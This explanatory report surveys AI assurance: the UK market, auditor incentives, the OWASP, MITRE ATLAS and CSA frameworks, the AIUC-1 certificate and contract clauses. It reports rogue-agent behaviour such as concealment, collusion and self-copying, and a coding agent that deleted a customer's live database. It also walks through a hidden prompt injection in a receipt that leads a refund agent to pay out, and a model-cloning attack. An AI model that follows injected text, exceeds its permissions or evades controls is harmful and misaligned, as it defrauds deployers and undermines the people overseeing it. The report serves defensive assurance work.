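Britain has the best published count of AI assurance companies. The UK government puts the number at over 524, though many of these do not independently assess other companies' AI. They employ about 12,500 people, or roughly 24 per company. The government's September 2025 roadmap also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms and describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. The government thinks the sector's contribution to the economy could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. This is better read as an ambition than a forecast, because it would take growth of about 30% a year from the 2024 figure of £1.01 billion.

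When the roadmap appeared, UKAS had not accredited anyone to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS listed seven certifiers near the end of its pilot and said that twelve more had applied. It accredited BSI in November. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported a second accreditation in March, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) shows that TUV UK was accredited by June, and LRQA has announced its own accreditation. At least four of the seven listed certifiers have therefore been accredited.

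Most of the 524 companies do not issue ISO certificates and have no use for this accreditation, so comparing four with 524 would exaggerate the problem. The more significant gap is that firms testing models for bias or security had no comparable accreditation to apply for. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers in the same announcement in which it advertised its own accreditation.

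The roadmap considered three things the government could support to raise quality: qualifications for individual assessors, certification of particular methods (such as a bias audit), and accreditation of whole firms. The government chose to begin with individuals. Methods were still changing, and certifying them too early might suggest a consensus that did not exist. Certification could also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, approval took an average of six months to a year. Accreditation needed standards, which were still few and narrow.

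The government therefore promised a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, draw up a skills framework and map what information assessors need from their clients. A register or professional certificate might come later. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods for highly capable AI, with a first round of applications due in spring 2026. By June the consortium had taken shape. According to techUK, BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on qualifications, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on measurement. techUK leads the industry advisory group.

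According to the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS has since extended the accreditation of PECB, a company that certifies individuals, to cover its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors, but there is still no equivalent for people who test models.

### Why the auditor might go easy

Competence is only half the worry, since a perfectly competent auditor may still have reasons to be lenient.

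The client chooses and pays the auditor. If Larkfield dislikes a strict report, it can hire a different auditor next time, while the bank that relies on the report has no say in the choice.

The auditor may also hope to sell the client other services. Deloitte markets advisory and assurance services together as "end-to-end support". If a firm designed Larkfield's controls and then examined them, it would be reviewing its own work. A firm that did not design them may still want the next consulting contract.

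The auditor also usually does not pay for the harm if its audit is wrong. Larkfield's customers lose their refunds, while the auditor keeps its fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* counters that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality of their work. Reputation does restrain auditors, but only when somebody discovers the bad audit.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor expects to earn $100,000 from Larkfield over the next two years, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points. Harshness would cost the auditor $40,000 on average. An undeserved pass has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost $500,000 in lost business, so its average cost is $10,000. In general, leniency pays when *q × F* exceeds *p × D*, where *F* is the income at stake, *q* the added chance of losing it, *p* the chance of exposure and *D* the damage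 from exposure. If the firm also hopes to earn $200,000 from advising Larkfield and would lose that along with the audit, *q × F* rises from $40,000 to $120,000.

The related market for SOC 2 reports suggests that auditors face real pressure to give easy passes. Many would still refuse to sign a false report at any price, and some clients want a strict auditor because their own customers distrust easy passes. In February 2026 the Journal of Accountancy published an article on how promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports threatened the reports' credibility. The journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the response. Accounting firms already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. The problem arose even though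 these firms hold licences and follow an ethics code. AI audits are too new to provide similar evidence for or against such pressure.

### Which remedies exist

Accreditation raises *p*, the chance of exposure. It exists for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and UKAS assessors have watched them at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. It is more than a formality, since ANAB's list of applicants in September 2026 still included four firms waiting for accreditation for this standard, one of them since March 2025. If accreditation raised the chance of exposure in the Larkfield example from 2% to 10%, an undeserved pass would cost the auditor $50,000 on average. That is more than the $40,000 at stake from the audit alone but less than the $120,000 once consulting is included. Certifiers also pay fees to the bodies that accredit them, so those bodies face a weaker version of the same conflict.

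Separating assurance from advice lowers *F*. ISO/IEC 42006 already forbids certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, although DNV's trial inspections show that a permitted service can come close to advice. Accountants have their own independence rules, and PwC UK describes its assurance as distinct from its advisory work. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further for auditors of frontier developers. It recommends that they avoid depending on any one client for a material share of revenue, publish their conflicts of interest in a register, and observe a cooling-off period before staff move between auditor and client. Other kinds of audit use such rules, but for frontier AI they are still only recommendations.

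Liability would raise *D*. A client can sue an accountant over a negligent opinion, and in some places others who relied on the opinion can sue too. The UK roadmap proposes no special liability for AI auditors. But heavier liability might drive careful firms out of a young market, or lead them to examine only narrow, safe claims.

The remaining idea is to let an insurer choose the auditor. The auditor's next job would then depend on a company that loses money when a bad risk passes the audit, so *q* would shrink or even change sign. Trout and colleagues don't propose this, but they do recommend that insurers consider the standards a policyholder has been audited against, use audit reports to speed up underwriting, and run or require performance tests. They also call for accreditation programmes for third-party auditors.

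The closest working example comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, which sells both certification and insurance for AI agents. Schellman became the first auditor that AIUC authorised to check companies against its AIUC-1 standard (Schellman, 2026). AIUC owns the standard and is not an independent accreditation body, although the announcement's headline uses the word "accredited". AIUC has a reason to want strict audits because it sells insurance, but it also has a reason to want many satisfied certification customers. Its dealings with KPMG illustrate the second motive. KPMG obtained the certificate and joined the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder described the deal as "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship".

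All of these remedies would work less well with frontier developers. There are only a few such companies, so an auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Bad audits could also take longer to discover. Customer complaints would probably expose a bad audit of Larkfield, but a bad audit of a model's ability to help attack a power grid might stay hidden for years, until an attack exposed it.

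## Security frameworks from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance

An auditor who examines Larkfield's refund agent needs to know what could go wrong with it. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves Larkfield to identify most of these problems itself, but security specialists have published free documents that name specific ones. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the weaknesses of AI applications. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body, lists the controls an organisation should have and ways to check that they work.

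### OWASP's ranked weaknesses

OWASP's best-known AI document is its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the third edition came out on 4 August 2026. Prompt injection is first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires). The other seven, in order, are supply-chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption (running up the owner's computing bill), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the stores a model retrieves text from, and careless handling of the model's output.

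Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that votes carry three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and incidents one-quarter. The most useful differences between the votes and the incident data concerned prompt injection and misinformation.

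Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overrated the danger. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Its place in the top ten rose from ninth to seventh. Air Canada's chatbot gave out misinformation without any attacker being involved.

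Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. OWASP also widened the entry on leaked system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to cover everything the model sees but the user does not. Earlier, only three categories had survived unchanged from the 2023 edition to the 2025 one, according to an anonymous web page, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026).

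In December 2025 OWASP published the first edition of a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, meaning those built on AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, credit hundreds of contributors and a review board with members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the US standards institute NIST. They insist the risks are not theoretical, and name an incident for six of the ten entries. The other four, which include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents, have no named incident in their post. Larkfield needs both lists because its agent answers questions like a chatbot and also moves money.

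### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, which is the attacker's goal at one stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* illustrates the framework with a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Getting access to the model and preparing the attack on a copy fall under the two tactics that ATLAS adds to the 14 it takes from ATT&CK.

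Contributors submit techniques and case studies to ATLAS, and MITRE grades each technique by the evidence for it instead of ranking entries or putting them to a vote. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades: "feasible" if the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. ATLAS therefore includes some techniques that have not been seen in real attacks. A company deciding what to fix first can filter the catalogue by grade.

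The ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in autumn 2025 to about 101 techniques, or 170 with their sub-techniques, and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. Some of this growth reflects more work on the catalogue rather than an increase in attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project in which companies including JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Siemens helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them about agents. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so any count goes out of date quickly.

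### The CSA's list of controls

The CSA published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes 243 controls in 18 domains, which industry experts agreed on by consensus. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reported in June that version 1.1 has 247. The matrix extends an older CSA list for cloud computing, and many of its controls, such as those on physical security, staff and business continuity, would suit any technology company. Only 13 are in the domain on model security.

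Each control has labels that show, among other things, the threat it addresses and who is responsible for it. The responsibility label matters to Larkfield, which controls its agent's permissions but not the underlying model's training. The CSA also supplies a 320-item questionnaire, and its *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) offers guidance on applying and assessing each control.

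Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) compares the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001. By the CSA's count, the ISO standard fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and misses five. The ISO standard can "cover" a control without requiring it, so this overlap doesn't make the two documents interchangeable. Bregkou describes the matrix as a way to put the ISO standard's requirements into practice.

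### One hidden instruction, four documents

Suppose a fraudster asks Larkfield's agent for a refund and attaches a receipt containing an instruction to approve the claim, invisible to human readers. The model receives the receipt's text together with Larkfield's instructions, with no enforced boundary between them, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

OWASP lists prompt injection as LLM01. The entry covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to a summary by the software vendor Respan, the input need not come from a user or be visible on screen, and it can arrive through an image, a retrieved document or the agent's own memory. OWASP advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to restrict what the model can do when that happens.

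ATLAS breaks the fraud into steps. The first is LLM Prompt Injection, followed by AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker gets the agent to use one of its tools, in this case the one that issues refunds. Larkfield can check whether each step would appear in its logs.

The matching control in the CSA's matrix is AIS-15, which lets an auditor check whether Larkfield has a defence against prompt injection and can show that it works. The auditor might ask for a diagram showing which text the agent treats as untrusted, the agent's permission settings, the log of a blocked attempt and, most usefully, the results of attack tests.

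In the test imagined earlier, 40 of 1,000 attempts to trick the agent succeeded, a rate of 4%. If attempts are independent, a fraudster who tries 50 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. A filter that lowers the rate to 1% still leaves a chance of about 40%. Suppose each false refund is worth $2,000. Fifty attempts would cost Larkfield $4,000 on average without the filter and $1,000 with it. If Larkfield instead capped the agent's refunds at $50 and had staff review anything larger, the average loss would fall to $100 even without the filter, provided the staff caught the false claims.

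Larkfield's refund cap is an example of what OWASP's agentic list calls "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, explains as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The cap is a more valuable safeguard than Larkfield's filter, and an auditor who checked only the filter would miss it.

### Citations and working controls

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the group within OWASP that writes both lists, reported over 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in its first 48 hours and more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures show interest in the group's work, but they don't show whether products have become more secure.

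Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon's cloud business refer to OWASP's earlier guides on agents. They also report that GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, put an OWASP proposal for naming agents into live use, though that proposal is separate from the Top 10. ThreatQ, a product that gathers threat information for security teams, imports ATLAS techniques and case studies, which lets its users look up attacks but does not stop them.

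Some of these frameworks cite one another, and some share contributors. OWASP's 2026 LLM list has an appendix that maps its risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS and the CSA's matrix. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, maps its controls to ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The security company Zenity helped MITRE write techniques about agents in 2025, and its chief technology officer sat on the review board for OWASP's agentic list. Agreement between the frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had reached it. Zenity and several of OWASP's sponsors also sell security for agents.

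Audits against the CSA's matrix are better evidence of implementation. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Zendesk had obtained third-party certification under the CSA's STAR for AI programme, and that Anthropic and Sierra had made submissions. These are only four companies, but the programme was new.

ATLAS may be at an earlier stage among software developers. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks put it in the "Assess" category of its regular technology review, which is for tools it considers worth exploring but does not recommend adopting (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). There seems to be no public survey of how many companies have implemented any of the three frameworks. The closest figure covers AI governance more broadly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing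 autonomous agents.

### What the frameworks offer outsiders

Most of these entries are about protecting an AI system and its owner from attackers. Model theft, excessive agency and rogue agents are more relevant to the harm a highly capable model could do to third parties.

All three organisations address model theft. OWASP includes cloning a model through repeated queries under "unbounded consumption", ATLAS has a tactic covering the theft of models and data, and the CSA's model security domain covers protecting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Preventing theft largely serves the public's interest as well as the owner's, because someone who stole the weights of a model like Mythos Preview could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. But it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or a paying customer from misusing one.

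The advice on excessive agency also helps outsiders. An agent that cannot send email cannot defraud strangers by email, whether an attacker has tricked it or it has made a mistake. But the advice depends on the deployer wanting a limited agent, and a criminal building an agent to break into hospitals would give it every tool it could use. Permission limits are also software, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws might find a way around them.

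OWASP's entry on rogue agents comes closest to the language safety researchers use about loss of human control. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds that such agents may collude or copy themselves. However, the harm they describe is on a much smaller scale. Palo Alto Networks calls rogue agents "autonomous insider threats", which makes the organisation running them the main victim. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. Neither source specifies a level of ability at which a developer should withhold a model.

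None of the twenty OWASP entries is about a customer who uses a working model to attack somebody else. The nine threat categories in the CSA's matrix include model theft and denial of service but not help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure. ATLAS comes somewhat closer because it covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules. A frontier developer could use those techniques to test whether its safeguards hold, but would need a different kind of test to learn how much damage an attacker could do after getting past them. These limits are reasonable in documents written mainly for people who build and defend applications, since Larkfield cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a model it rents.

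The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledged the gap in April 2026. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) described many existing controls as too abstract to validate, too static to capture how a running system behaves, or "too narrow to address systemic failure modes". It announced an annex that would add new controls and tests to the matrix. Assessors might check, for example, that an agent cannot bypass human approval and that a kill switch works under pressure. Most of the published examples concern keeping control of an agent, though the plan also includes resistance to jailbreaks. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is paying for the work.

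The annex is still being developed. The April plan scheduled the writing of the controls for June to September 2026, but the later project page, CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, shows it continuing into 2027. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) was still inviting qualified experts to join the group that drafts and tests the controls. Pilot audits are due in 2027 and the finished annex in December of that year.

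## Certificates for AI security and AI agents beyond ISO

While the Cloud Security Alliance works on its annex, buyers who want more than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can ask for newer certificates that focus on security or AI agents. The most detailed is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

Such a certificate would help the bank considering Larkfield's agent, which wants to know how often a stranger can talk the agent into paying out. Sensiba, which audits against both standards, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Chris Roe, a partner at the firm, says buyers are asking questions that "policies alone cannot settle". Agents make those questions more pressing because they can behave differently on every run, hold passwords and act on text from untrusted sources.

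Most of the evidence of demand for AI agent certification comes from people with a stake in it. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, quotes a former security chief of Google Cloud: "we need a SOC 2 for AI agents". The security executive Lenny Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He writes that the clearest reason to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it, but also gives reasons that apply even if they don't.

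### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC released the AIUC-1 standard in mid-2025, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and revises it every quarter. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six areas. Its text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

Accountability is the largest area, with 15 requirements, such as failure plans, activity logs and checks on suppliers. Safety has 12, mostly about harmful or off-topic answers. Security has ten, including defences against prompt injection, and data and privacy has eight. Reliability has four, two on false answers and two on how an agent uses its tools. The last area, society, has one requirement on cyberattacks and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

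Some requirements are mandatory and others optional, and which ones apply also depends on what the agent can do. For example, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of one requirement, marks outside tests for false answers as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. Each requirement separates core controls from supplemental ones. AIUC's submission says that the requirements to let users pause, stop or redirect an agent and to flag high-risk outputs for human review are optional. These two are among the requirements in the standard most closely related to concerns about losing control of an AI system.

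The submission also works through the case of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, which could happen at Larkfield. The company shows which tools the agent may use, what transaction limits apply, and where it records each use of a tool. Larkfield's $50 refund cap would therefore count towards its certificate. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental. At least every three months, outside testers try to make the agent exceed its authority.

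Accredited auditors examine the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. Schellman estimates that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Sensiba reports that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. The certificate is valid for 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

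LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version of the standard. The July text has two additions, which mainly concern agents that write code. Under the first, an agent should detect passwords and access keys that a user pastes in and keep them out of the code it generates. Under the second, it should avoid weaknesses in that code, for instance by using established login methods and checking that any software package it recommends exists. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who registers one of those names can get malicious code into a customer's product.

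### Auditors and certificate holders

Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on 4 November, after holding a provisional one while it completed a witness audit, in which an accreditor watches the auditor at work. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls. AIUC accredits these firms itself.

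Certificate holders include KPMG, for an agent it built, and the finance-software company BlackLine. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine describes itself as the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", a narrow category. AIUC's submission does not give the total number of certificate holders. The consortium behind the standard has grown from about 60 security leaders, according to Schellman, to more than 250, according to Sensiba, although joining it is much easier than passing an audit.

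Two established bodies have also associated themselves with AIUC-1. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began letting companies in its STAR Registry display an AIUC-1 mark if they hold the certificate (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). Sensiba lists the Alliance among the standard's developers, so this is not quite an outside endorsement. In October the American accountants' body, the AICPA, announced a partnership with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. AIUC-1 adds the risks specific to agents, which a SOC 2 report does not cover.

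### STAR for AI and HITRUST

The Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI in 2025 to assess companies against its AI Controls Matrix. A company can submit its own answers or hire an outside auditor, so a buyer who finds a supplier in the registry should check which the supplier did.

STAR for AI covers more of the supply chain than AIUC-1. In June 2026 the Alliance published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, for auditors of companies that develop, train and distribute models. An auditor could use them at a frontier developer or at a small firm that adapts someone else's model.

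HITRUST, an American organisation known for security certification in health care, has drafted AI security requirements that also extend beyond the deployer. *Shared responsibility for… AI?* argues that a company can manage an AI system's risks only if everyone who contributes to the system shares the work, including the application's maker, the model provider and any data brokers. For Larkfield, this would mean agreeing with its model provider on who handles which risk, and measuring how well each side does it.

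### False answers under four schemes

Trout and colleagues compared AIUC-1 with STAR for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Four authors, including the lead author, list AIUC as their affiliation, although the report's disclaimer mentions only three. They say they applied the same criteria to every scheme and noted AIUC-1's disadvantages. The other authors take no position on AIUC-1's relative merits. The table draws on the report's comparison, with the AIUC-1 entry checked against the July 2026 text.

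| Scheme | Issuer | What it examines | Updates | Performance thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, a private company | An AI agent and the controls around it | Quarterly | Required, according to Trout and colleagues; no figures in the published requirements |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body | Security controls across the AI supply chain | No stated schedule | Testing required, no threshold |
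| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | How an organisation manages AI | Every few years, probably five | Testing required, no threshold |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government body | How an organisation handles AI risk; no certificate | Every few years | Testing recommended, no threshold |

The four frameworks differ in how they treat "hallucinations", false answers that a model makes up. Trout and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as the most prescriptive of the four. It has a requirement devoted to hallucinations, and they write that certification depends on passing outside tests. NIST's supplement on generative AI also identifies the problem but only recommends safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix covers it under a general control on checking outputs. According to Trout and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations.

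The July text of AIUC-1 supports part of this account. It names the problem and lists safeguards such as fact-checking tools, citations and warnings on uncertain answers. However, most of these are examples, so a company has more choice than the word "prescriptive" suggests.

AIUC-1's requirement on outside testing calls for qualified testers, a quarterly assessment, and a record of the results and fixes, but it sets no maximum error rate. AIUC may well apply one when it runs the tests, but a buyer cannot learn it from the published requirements. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkfield could respond to its agent's 3.1% error rate by raising its own limit. Under AIUC-1, an outsider would measure the rate and AIUC would decide whether to certify, which makes the process more independent. The bank still could not tell from the certificate whether the agent had passed comfortably or narrowly at 3.1%.

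Trout and colleagues also slightly understate the guidance in the ISO standard. They write that its control on verification and validation provides no further guidance, but Annex B gives advice on test data and error rates.

### Conflicts, revisions and gaming

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose inflated ratings of paying clients contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. According to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC's team also looks for gaps in a client's controls and helps to close them before AIUC decides whether to certify. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving their certification clients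 that kind of help.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their company directly, but the size of the hit depends on its contracts. According to Mindgard, AIUC earns a commission on the policies an insurer writes and a contingent commission, which typically depends on how profitable those policies are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client pays a $100,000 premium, of which AIUC receives $15,000 outright and another $5,000 if claims stay low. A $1 million claim would cost the insurer $1 million and AIUC $5,000, so AIUC would bear only a small part of the loss directly. The founders' argument still has some force, because AIUC would also risk losing the insurer's business, which could matter far more.

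In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If one company's tests miss a type of attack, every agent it certifies may be vulnerable to it.

Quarterly revision also makes certificates harder to compare. A certificate from January 2026 remains valid into January 2027, although its holder may never have been audited against the new requirements on secrets and generated code. AIUC merged two old requirements into others and reworded several more. A buyer comparing two certificates therefore needs to know which version each auditor used. AIUC publishes a history of changes that buyers can use to compare versions, though the work is laborious.

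Trout and colleagues argue that slower revision also has drawbacks. AI abilities and attack methods change every few months, so a standard that stays fixed must either go out of date or use phrases such as "best practices", which give an auditor little to check. This is a fair defence of frequent updates, but they do not catch everything. The July 2026 release still points companies to NIST's 2023 list of attacks on AI, while AIUC's submission cites the 2025 edition.

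Companies can also game a test. If testers reused the same thousand attacks each quarter, Larkfield could train its filter to recognise them. Its measured failure rate might fall from 4% to almost zero, while fraudsters using new wording still succeeded as often as before. Using new attacks each quarter would help prevent this. Larkfield could also submit a cautious version of the agent for testing and sell a less cautious one. The auditor's review of production code and logs would help catch that.

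Suppliers can more easily avoid requirements by narrowing the scope of the certificate. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which systems to certify and where each one begins and ends. AIUC's submission proposes definitions of both an agent and the wider system around it for the regulators' glossary. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

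### Catastrophic misuse and the model's developer

Two requirements in AIUC-1 go beyond ordinary reliability and security. F001 concerns the use of AI for cyberattacks, and F002 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Resilient Cyber describes both as mandatory but calls this area one of the more aspirational parts of the standard.

The core control under each is very short. For F002, it is the model developer's test results on the relevant capabilities and the measures against them. Larkfield could meet it by obtaining and filing the developer's report. Monitoring users for signs of weapons work is supplemental. Outsiders must test Larkfield's agent for false answers every three months, but the evidence on weapons can come entirely from the model's developer.

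This division of labour is sensible for a refund agent. Larkfield has no biologists, and it would be wasteful for thousands of deployers to repeat the same dangerous tests. The requirement may also put some pressure on developers to publish results, because their customers would otherwise struggle to get certified. But the text does not specify what the results must show, so a developer that found its model gave substantial help with a weapon would still have supplied test results. AIUC could refuse the certificate in that case, but no published threshold obliges it to.

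The supplier requirement does not fill the gap, because it requires Larkfield to check how its model provider handles data, security and legal compliance but does not mention dangerous abilities. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 has no controls for upstream model providers. AIUC's submission recommends that regulators and industry develop consistent disclosures from those providers, notices when models change, and checks that many customers can share. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have to produce an equivalent of a SOC 2 Type II report, which covers how controls worked over a period of time.

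NIST's guidance comes closest to addressing the most important decision, which a developer makes before a model exists. myctrl.tools' *Establish a test plan and response policy* reproduces an action from NIST's generative AI supplement. It says that before developing a highly capable model, a company should plan how to test periodically for misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or offensive cyber capabilities, and how to respond. The advice is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate that a developer could lose by ignoring it.

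## Contract clauses and vendor questionnaires

A buyer can make voluntary advice binding by writing it into a contract. The bank considering Larkfield's refund agent can send Larkfield a list of questions and ask for proof of the answers. It can then put the most important answers into the contract, reserve a right to inspect, and stop paying if Larkfield breaks the agreement, though a buyer in a hurry may only send the questions.

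### From an answer to an obligation

The bank could write its own questions or use a shared list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) turns the controls in the Alliance's matrix into questions such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" It has a section where the supplier justifies its answers and provides evidence. Companies can use the questions to assess themselves or, according to the Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025), their vendors.

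A "yes" to a question about audit policies would give the bank little idea of how often the agent pays out on a false claim. Suppose the bank adds its own question about who checks refunds above $50. Larkfield replies that its staff review every one. The bank cannot verify that from a form, so it asks for the agent's permission settings, a month of logs and the latest attack tests.

Evidence matters even for seemingly simple questions, such as whether a supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims on its security page that its consumer and business products and models are covered under the standard, but the company's July compliance table omits the standard. Someone filling in a questionnaire could answer "yes" or leave a blank, depending on which page they consulted.

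Larkfield's statement about staff reviews describes its practice on the day it filled in the form. Writing that statement into the contract makes it a promise that lasts as long as the agreement. The bank can also require Larkfield to report serious errors and to give notice before switching to a new underlying model. A right to audit lets the bank check that Larkfield keeps these promises, and a remedy, such as suspending the agent or ending the contract, gives Larkfield a reason to keep them.

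Suppose the staff reviews cost Larkfield $60,000 a year, and Larkfield would lose $200,000 in profit if the bank caught it skipping them. If the bank never inspects, it might have a 10% chance of noticing. Skipping the reviews would then cost Larkfield $20,000 on average and save it $60,000. If a yearly inspection raised the chance to 50%, the average cost would rise to $100,000, and Larkfield would do better to keep its promise, even though the wording of the clause hadn't changed.

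There is little evidence on how often buyers go this far. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "becoming a practical vendor requirement" for AI companies. But it found no verified adoption rate, and it leaves open how soon buyers will require the certificate by default rather than prefer it. It also warns that suppliers without one may face longer questionnaires and slower sales. That gives suppliers a commercial reason to get certified, but also suggests that some buyers accept the certificate instead of asking detailed questions.

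### Buyers that write the terms

The more a supplier needs a buyer's business, the more the buyer can demand. A small shop that wants Larkfield's agent will probably have to accept Larkfield's standard contract, while the bank can negotiate. A very large company can write its own rules and apply them to every supplier.

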